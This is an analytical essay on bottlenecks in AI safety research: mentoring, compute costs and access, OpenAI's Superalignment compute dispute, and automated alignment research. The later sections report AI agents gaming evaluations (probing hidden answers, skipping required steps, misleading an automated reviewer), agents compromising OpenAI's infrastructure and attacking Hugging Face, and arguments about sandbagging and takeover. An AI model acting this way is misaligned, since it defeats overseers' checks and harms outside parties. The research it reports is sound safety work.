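On the commenter's forecast, a five-year project would keep 50% of its value instead of 80%. That difference would seldom settle a choice between two careers, because one option is often several times better than another. The claim that early work counts for more matters at least as much. Suppose there is an 80% chance that only two years remain and a 20% chance that ten do. A mentor who starts training a successor loses 0.4 senior-years if time runs out after two years. If ten years remain, the successor works for six of them and the field gains 5.2. On average the gain is

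(80% × −0.4) + (20% × 5.2) = 0.72 senior-years

A mentor with rather short timelines should still train someone, unless a year of senior work is worth more than about 3.3 times as much when AI comes early as when it comes late. If half the trainees leave, that threshold falls to about 1.4. Nobody has measured the ratio, and reasonable people could put it above or below these thresholds.

Trainees risk more than mentors do, because they commit all their time. Kidd, who helps run MATS, suggests that trainees write down the best plan for an early, a middle and a late date, estimate how much good each plan would do, and multiply that estimate by the chance of that date. Kidd suspected that many people rushed into urgent projects without enough experience to contribute much. One commenter thought the opposite mistake was common, with people choosing doctorates and overlooking what they could do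 soon in policy or public outreach.

A trainee can also change course. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* notes that students can leave if forecasts shorten or a better job appears, though this may upset their supervisors. Isola (2026) adds in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* that a doctoral student can follow the research frontier as it moves. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises readers to think harder about whether a particular programme suits them than about the median forecast. These points favour doctorates in which students work on safety from the first year, because those who leave after two years will still have done some useful research.

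### How quickly can experienced people switch?

Leaders were already asking for experienced recruits in 2018, when 80,000 Hours invited comments on what the movement lacked. One leader wanted mid-career people with relevant expertise and experience at well-run organisations, and another wanted senior people to mentor juniors.

How quickly people can switch to AI safety depends on the job. Todd says people can often move into policy within about a year. A security chief or an experienced manager can use most of their old skills, and mainly needs to learn what the organisation is trying to protect or achieve. But Nanda warns that taste in research problems often transfers poorly from other fields, and that experienced researchers can bring harmful habits. A physicist with 20 years' experience may learn the methods in months and still need a mentor to say which questions matter.

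Some new programmes are based on the assumption that a short introduction is enough. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Both are too new to have results. Nobody seems to have tracked a group of mid-career entrants from their first day to their first independent project, so the only evidence is impressions from advisers and employers.

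The 0.7 years in the table also excludes the time spent searching for a hire. A search of six to 12 months, like GiveWell's, would move break-even to between 1.2 and 1.7 years. That is still within a two-year horizon, but an employer that starts looking a year from now would break even after the two years are up.

Some groups may not need more research leads in the near term. According to Todd, METR recently had about 20 useful projects in mind but only enough engineers for two or three. With two years left, several good engineers would help such a group more than another research lead.

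## How far does access to compute limit safety research?

A group like METR, which has more project ideas than engineers to carry them out, would gain little from extra chips. Other researchers have ideas and time but can't run their experiments. They usually say they lack compute, which may mean that they have no chips, that they can't afford to rent any, or that an AI company won't let them look inside its model. A grant can pay for rented chips but can't make a company give researchers that access.

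### What experiments cost

Many safety experiments use a company's model over the internet. The researcher sends it questions or tasks, records the answers, and pays for each token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Suppose a test for deception has 1,000 scenarios, the researcher runs each one ten times, and each run uses 20,000 tokens at $10 per million. The bill is

1,000 × 10 × 20,000 × ($10 ÷ 1,000,000) = $2,000

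If each run were a long programming task that used two million tokens, the bill would be $200,000.

Other experiments need the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some developers publish theirs, and anyone with enough chips can then study what happens inside these open-weight models or train them a little further on new examples (fine-tuning). The chips are usually graphics processors, or GPUs. According to Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, Amazon charged about $650,000 to reserve eight A100s, a common research GPU, for five years:

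$650,000 ÷ (8 GPUs × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.86 per GPU-hour

At that price, a week of fine-tuning or interpretability work on four A100s costs about $1,250. Short rentals often cost more per hour.

Training a model from scratch takes longer. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps for several models and worked out from that how long each full run would take. The costs below come from applying the same hourly price to their results for Pythia, a family of small language models.

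| Size of model (parameters) | Days on four A100s | Days on eight A100s | Rental cost on eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 12 | 6 | $2,100 |
| 1 billion | 18 | 9 | $3,200 |
| 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | $12,500 |
| 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | $27,000 |

These times depend on well-chosen software settings. With default settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would have taken 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. Doubling the number of chips would at best have cut the 41 days to 20.5, so a skilled engineer could save more time here than four extra A100s.

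Papers rarely give enough detail to work out what the research cost. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 conference papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Only about one in six papers gave the number of GPUs, and the median among those was four. The team also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects typically had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Four A100 GPUs running continuously for that long would cost about $22,000, while four full-time people on $100,000 a year would cost about $135,000. Students earn less and contributors often work part-time, but salaries would still usually be the larger expense. Compute may have cost more than the papers suggest, since 46% of authors whose numbers the team could compare had used more GPUs than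 they reported, often for experiments they left out.

### Who has chips, and who has access?

| Where the researcher works | Chips | The strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs, shared with everyone else there | Can study the company's own models from the inside, if it agrees |
| Nonprofit | Whatever it can rent or borrow | Usually paid access only, though a few groups test models by invitation |
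| University | Typically four GPUs at a time, often from a campus cluster of a few hundred | Usually paid access only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Priority on national supercomputers | Tests some models before release |

The cluster sizes come from *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation. AI companies don't usually publish how much of their compute goes to safety teams.

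The figure of four GPUs for a typical academic comes from a survey that Khandelwal's team ran in April 2024. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions replied, most of them doctoral students who had heard about it from colleagues or on social media. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting chips, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a turn, and longer before conference deadlines. One professor's college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer GPUs. The survey is small and old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relied on it in November.

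A newcomer on a good fellowship may have more compute than that. MATS offers each fellow $16,000 a month for compute, enough to keep about 12 A100s running all the time at $1.86 an hour each. University researchers can often find chips to rent but lack the money to pay for them.

UK AISI, the British government's institute, has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. AI companies also let it test models before release. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), its researchers checked whether an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. A university would have needed Anthropic's permission to run that test before the model's release, however much computing power it had.

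### What researchers say they lack

The largest survey on this question dates from 2022. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, collected email addresses for about 31,000 AI researchers in the United States and received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who finished were academics. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*.

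Among survey respondents, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most important recent project, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. These ratings don't measure which resources were scarce. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes a better question for finding a bottleneck, which was what respondents would pay for first if their project's budget doubled. In response, 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would buy compute.

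A lack of compute still led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least sometimes in the previous two years, though 43% had never rejected one for that reason. The heaviest users were the most worried about getting enough. Some lighter users may have chosen projects that needed little compute because they could not get more. They could then truthfully report having enough for their current project, even if they would have preferred a different one.

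Most replies also came in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. At the eight conferences Hao and colleagues examined, foundation models accounted for 2% of papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Because of this change, and because the surveyed researchers were not safety specialists, the survey is weak evidence about AI safety in 2026.

The later figures are only moderately more worrying. In each year from 2022 to 2024, about half or more of the projects in Hao's author survey used one to four GPUs. Among the published papers, only the 13% that trained models from scratch used significantly more GPUs than the others. Most safety researchers study or modify existing models, so their needs should usually be closer to those of the other 87%. But this evidence comes from people who finished a project, so it leaves out anyone who gave up for lack of GPUs.

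Hao's team also found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more cited papers, but rich institutions have other advantages, such as well-known staff. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences.

There is little direct evidence from safety work. In Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*, 30% of practitioners named problems with human feedback as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work, 24% named evaluation, 22% gaps in theory, and 15% compute and other resources. Prolific sells human feedback, so the first result deserves some suspicion, but it had less reason to play down compute in favour of theory. Coefficient Giving's technical team did not list compute among its main bottlenecks in early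 2025, though it did list funding, which buys compute. When the UK institute announced its alignment grants in February 2026, it presented compute as one need alongside people, time and collaboration.

Compute therefore seems to seriously limit a minority of safety researchers, especially those who train models, run very long tests or depend on a university cluster. Most of the others would probably benefit more from another good colleague than from four more GPUs.

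### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Safety researchers at a company with plenty of chips may not get access to them. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI disbanded the team.

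*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with the team. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between budgets. The team still published research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

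In April 2026 Tech Brew reported a *New Yorker* finding that the team had received only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. The promise was so vague that this might not technically have broken it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

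The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company triples its compute after making such a pledge, 20% of the old total is less than 7% of the new one.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. One said it had existed from the start. Five others said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its budget. After Leike's criticism, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stressed rigorous testing of models in development, which suggests that they also disagreed with the team about which safety work mattered most.

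The OpenAI team had about 25 people, well-known leaders and an employer with an enormous supply of chips. But it lacked priority over the company's other projects, and no outside donor could have bought that priority. If OpenAI had promised the team a specific number of GPU-hours each quarter and published how many the team used, outsiders could at least have seen whether the company was keeping its promise.

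### Public machines, grants and company credits

The Alignment Project, the UK institute's grant scheme, offers compute as well as money. It launched with £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* adds that Anthropic would provide compute. Divided equally among the first 60 projects, the Amazon credits come to about £83,000 each, enough to run seven A100s for a year at the earlier price. Some of the projects are in mathematics or economics and need few chips, so others could have more.

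The scheme's weakness is that researchers cannot count on another round. The UK AI Security Institute promised in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* to take new applications in the summer of 2026. By August, according to the scheme's website, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year.

British researchers can also apply to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. One percent of its yearly capacity could run about 40 projects that each used four chips continuously for 123 days. An official evaluation, summarised in Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026), counted 414 projects from 43 universities. Capacity had been sufficient so far, but the evaluators saw signs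 of strain as start-ups backed by a government fund also received computing time. Projects must take place in the UK, so most of the world's safety researchers cannot apply.

The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming permanent. NSF is spending $35 million over five years on a centre to run it (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, this centre will not buy computers, so the supply of chips depends on what government agencies and companies contribute. Safety researchers also compete for these chips with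 chemists and other users of AI.

Credits from AI companies are quick to use and work well for testing those companies' own models. But a company can stop giving them, which is a risk for researchers whose results embarrass it. Independent groups have also offered help. *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* is a forum post about whether safety researchers wanted a shared cluster. In it, a member of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, invited anyone held back by compute to get in touch.

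Open-weight models may help most, because they remove the need for permission. Meta's Llama models were the most widely used in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied. But researchers still need chips to run open-weight models. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of the larger A100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. A trillion-parameter model needs 25, far more than the typical academic can use. Khandelwal's team found that 41% of the academics they surveyed could not even spread one job across several machines.

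Compressing a model lets it fit on fewer chips but may change the behaviour a researcher wants to study. Doctoral students at the University of Utah are using computers provided through the NAIRR pilot to test how reliable and trustworthy compressed language models are, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

### What outsiders still cannot do

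Nonprofits and universities can train small models, but not at the scale of the leading companies. If a dangerous tendency appears only in very large models, or only after a company's full course of training, outside researchers cannot rerun that training with one change to find the cause. More money would help, but the computing power needed to match the companies keeps growing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* estimates that the computing power used to train notable models doubles every five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year.

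Outsiders also can't normally do interpretability work on the strongest closed models, however many chips they have. Paid access lets them see what a model writes, but not read or alter the calculations behind it. They can study an open-weight model instead and hope the results carry over. Only a company and those it invites can test its internal monitoring under real conditions, or check how its own staff use a model before release. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire can do some of this work inside OpenAI under their arrangement with the company. Other groups would need a similar invitation, or a law requiring companies to admit them.

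## Do AI research assistants turn a shortage of people into a shortage of compute?

Safety researchers use compute to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI models that do part of the research. If a model can propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and report the result about as well as a junior researcher, an organisation can get more research done by running more copies of it. The organisation pays for the copies by the token and doesn't have to advertise a job or train anyone for a year. A shortage of researchers then becomes a shortage of compute, which donors can relieve much faster.

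Copies of an AI research assistant need chips to run on, and the experiments they propose need more chips and time. Somebody also has to decide what the copies should work on and check their results. If only experienced people can do that, buying more AI labour is rather like admitting more juniors to a field that lacks mentors.

### Can AI models do safety research?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an early test at Anthropic. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem when they have to supervise models smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods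 and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

These results came from very small models and only partly carried over. The agents developed their methods on a test about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. The team suspected it had not drawn out the larger model's judgements well enough.

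The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge without running.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten problems, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find training methods that improved a small model's scores on several public tests. Each attempt used one GPU for about 30 minutes. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap to a perfect score, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The methods also improved results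 on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

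The difference in cost is large all the same. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while each agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost

5 × 6.4 × $4 = $128

If renting a GPU for each agent added $4 an hour, the total would be about $256. An idea that a person spent eight hours on cost up to $1,200 before testing.

Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their scores, even when five agents each got a different one. But in the April experiment, agents had improved faster when each began with a different broad direction. The two experiments used different problems and models, so it isn't clear whether better models have made this kind of guidance unnecessary.

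In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap across the ten problems, as measured by an automated audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training process. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only those ten problems, so the trial does not show that Sonnet 5 could have aligned the model alone.

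Agents have done much worse without a score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to investigate the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at backing out of dead ends. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges had written the originals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also gave an early answer of "No", based on a separate test by Epoch AI. Models have improved since July, so these results show the weaknesses of particular agents rather than a lasting limit.

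### What AI companies report

The companies building these models say their own research is heavily automated. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

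Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

These figures measure activity more than progress. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's. Over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. METR (2026) warns that the size of AI's contribution is hard to compare with human effort, and that reports favour successes. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that nearly all the evidence comes from what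 companies choose to publish, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

### Can more labour make up for fewer experiments?

A large team can sometimes manage with less compute by designing its experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. How far research labour can replace experimental compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between them. Suppose a group starts with one unit of each, and AI then multiplies its labour while its experimental compute stays the same. With equal weights on the two inputs, its output grows as follows.

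| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |

If σ is 0.5, the group can at most double its output by running more agents, but if σ is 2.58, agents could increase its output far more than that without more chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu got their two conflicting estimates of σ, 2.58 and roughly zero, from the same data. They wanted to know whether AI that improves itself could set off runaway progress without more chips, which in their model is plausible if σ is above 1 and unlikely if it is below. Their data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace staff, a company should use much more compute per employee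 when pay rises relative to the price of compute. In their first model,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of compute. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. An estimate of 2.58 means that doubling pay relative to the price of compute goes with about six times as much compute per employee. By this measure, the two are good substitutes.

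But the companies' largest models were also growing, and testing an idea at nearly full size required more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu's second model therefore counts experiments instead of raw compute, dividing a company's research compute by the amount it uses to train its main models. This adds a term for training compute, T:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + a constant

Each unit of compute got cheaper, but the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than pay. In both models, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first, they bought much more of something that had become cheap, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second, they spent a larger share on something that had become expensive, which suggests that they had no good replacement for it. The second model's estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model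 but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither estimate is solid. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, although the second model is meant for studying that number. Calculating compute prices a different way lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which would put a ceiling on what extra labour could achieve.

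Other economic models mostly assume an answer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* sets σ at 1 and gives intellectual labour a weight of 70%, roughly its share of American research spending. Ten times as much labour would then produce five times as much research. But that share is based on research of all kinds, much of it nothing like training AI models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves out compute for experiments, though it acknowledges that a shortage of this compute could slow progress.

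#### Is safety research cheaper to run?

Whitfill and Wu's second model matters less if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, as many safety researchers try to do. The 1,601 attempts that Chen and colleagues logged would take about 800 GPU-hours at half an hour each, or $3,200 at $4 an hour, excluding the tests afterwards. A small nonprofit could afford that. For this kind of work, AI labour can grow a lot before there are too few chips for experiments.

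Small experiments are useful only if their results also hold for large models, and the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear gain. Chen and colleagues also expect harder problems to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. An agent could then test only a handful of ideas in the time it now takes to test hundreds. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than the models' general abilities, which are easier to measure. Safety research would then become more urgent and, at the same time, more like the research in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

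Other safety research needs hardly any experiments. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes between running experiments, engineering to make a particular system more aligned, and conceptual research on what an aligned system would be and how to measure alignment. More chips for experiments would do little for conceptual research. Agents could produce any amount of it, but people would still have to judge which parts were good.

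### Why people might stay scarce

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they can only think hard about whether an argument works, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. Much research on making AI more capable is number-go-up research. Alignment research includes more normal science, which Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating, but also some conceptual research.

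Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using those agents to test ways of checking the rest. For example, they could study how well a model trained on easy-to-check tasks behaves on hard-to-check ones. Automating the research would also take experienced people, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith thinks the effort could fail for lack of time, staff or compute even if the agents are good enough.

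One critic, as Carlsmith understood the objection, expected companies to train AI systems to win people's long-term approval. The critic thought this would work for many tasks but not for alignment, because nobody could penalise a system after an AI takeover, the failure that matters most. The objection assumes that such systems would pursue hidden aims. If they did, they might also do poor research on purpose, and Carlsmith agrees that researchers would then need much stronger checks.

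Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that plans like Carlsmith's could fail even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They worry that agents will produce a convincing case that the next model is safe when it isn't. Making such a case requires judging how much a test on a small model reveals about a larger one, and how far several tests share the same weakness.

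Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

But if there is a 10% chance that all five tests rest on the same false assumption, there is at least a 10% chance that they all miss the problem. Adding 50 more tests that rest on that assumption would not bring the chance below 10%. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, so a thousand of them could provide much less independent evidence than a thousand people.

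Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents' mistakes will be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. Later experiments usually expose a mistake in physics, but in alignment a company might rely on a mistaken safety case to release a dangerous system, and there might be no chance to correct it. Chen and colleagues accept that the argument applies to research that is hard to check, and chose problems that public tests could score.

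Misbehaving agents can also slow research directly. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Fortune (2026) reports that they launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it tightened security. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. But eight of those attempts involved misleading an automated reviewer, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

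#### How much does checking slow things down?

Anthropic has found that people there cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit its overall pace. Suppose agents can do 80% of a research project ten times as fast, while a person still has to choose the question and check the results, which took the other 20% of the time. The whole project then goes

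1 ÷ (20% + 80% ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times as fast

Even if the agents worked instantly, the research would go only five times as fast. If an agent's work is harder to check than a colleague's, so that the human part takes twice as long, the overall speedup from agents that work ten times as fast falls to about 2.1 times. A group in this position would gain more from another good reviewer than from faster agents.

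People's advantage in judgement may not last. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged the suggestions, which is a reason for some caution about these results. They suggest that a model can already help a researcher who is stuck but should not yet overrule one who is doing well.

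Money for compute replaces years of skilled labour in work where a computer can check the result. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes a project at Resolution, which is led by Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors. One researcher worked with agents to write a 112-page plan for turning a difficult piece of mathematics into a form a computer can check. Agents then carried out the plan in about a week, producing 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000. Because a computer can verify every step, people only have to confirm that the theorem states what they meant and is useful for safety.

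### What it means for funders and newcomers

A nonprofit researcher who used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher would spend about $150,000 a year on it, assuming 250 working days at public prices. McAleese's 2025 list had roughly 500 technical staff outside AI companies. Giving all of them that much would cost

500 × $150,000 = $75 million a year

Philanthropists can easily afford this out of the $1.5 billion they expect to give in 2026. But if those researchers needed as much compute as OpenAI's heaviest users, it would cost at least $875 million a year, more than half of that $1.5 billion. Compute would then seriously constrain nonprofits, even if their experiments were cheap.

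That possibility is a reason to save some money. If the amount of AI research a dollar buys doubled every year, $1 million saved for two years would buy four times as much as it does today. But the savings would be useful only if AI companies still sold access to their best models then, and if people knew what to ask for. Funders can't buy experienced reviewers or well-tested ways of measuring deception at short notice, so they have good reason to pay for those now and keep some money back for compute.

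Cotton-Barratt draws a similar conclusion about what to fund. Philanthropists gain little by speeding up the development of agents that can run experiments, because AI companies will build them anyway to make their products more capable. Once experiments are easy to run, however, knowing which measurements are worth improving becomes more valuable. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing good tests. This work suits people who can spot how an agent might get a high score without solving the problem.

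The outlook is worse for juniors whose main skill is running other people's experiments. Chen's agents beat the ideas of researchers who had more experience than most people leaving a fellowship, and employers told MATS in late 2025 that they expected to need fewer juniors for such work. If employers hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get the years of practice that now produce senior researchers, and the field could later run short of people who can check what the agents do.

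Agents could also make juniors easier to train. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as people took these problems to agents, and one team ended its office hours. A mentor who no longer has to help with broken code has more time to explain why a question is not worth asking, and a newcomer with agents can test many more ideas in a year. A fellowship could therefore have fellows direct agents and grade the fellows on the mistakes they catch.

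Companies that own chips gain the most from AI research assistants. Their researchers can use agents without paying public prices and get models before anyone else. For example, only Anthropic could have asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8. But a company that owns chips may not give them to its safety teams. When OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model in August, its researchers soon moved most of the freed computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop across the training work that OpenAI analysed.
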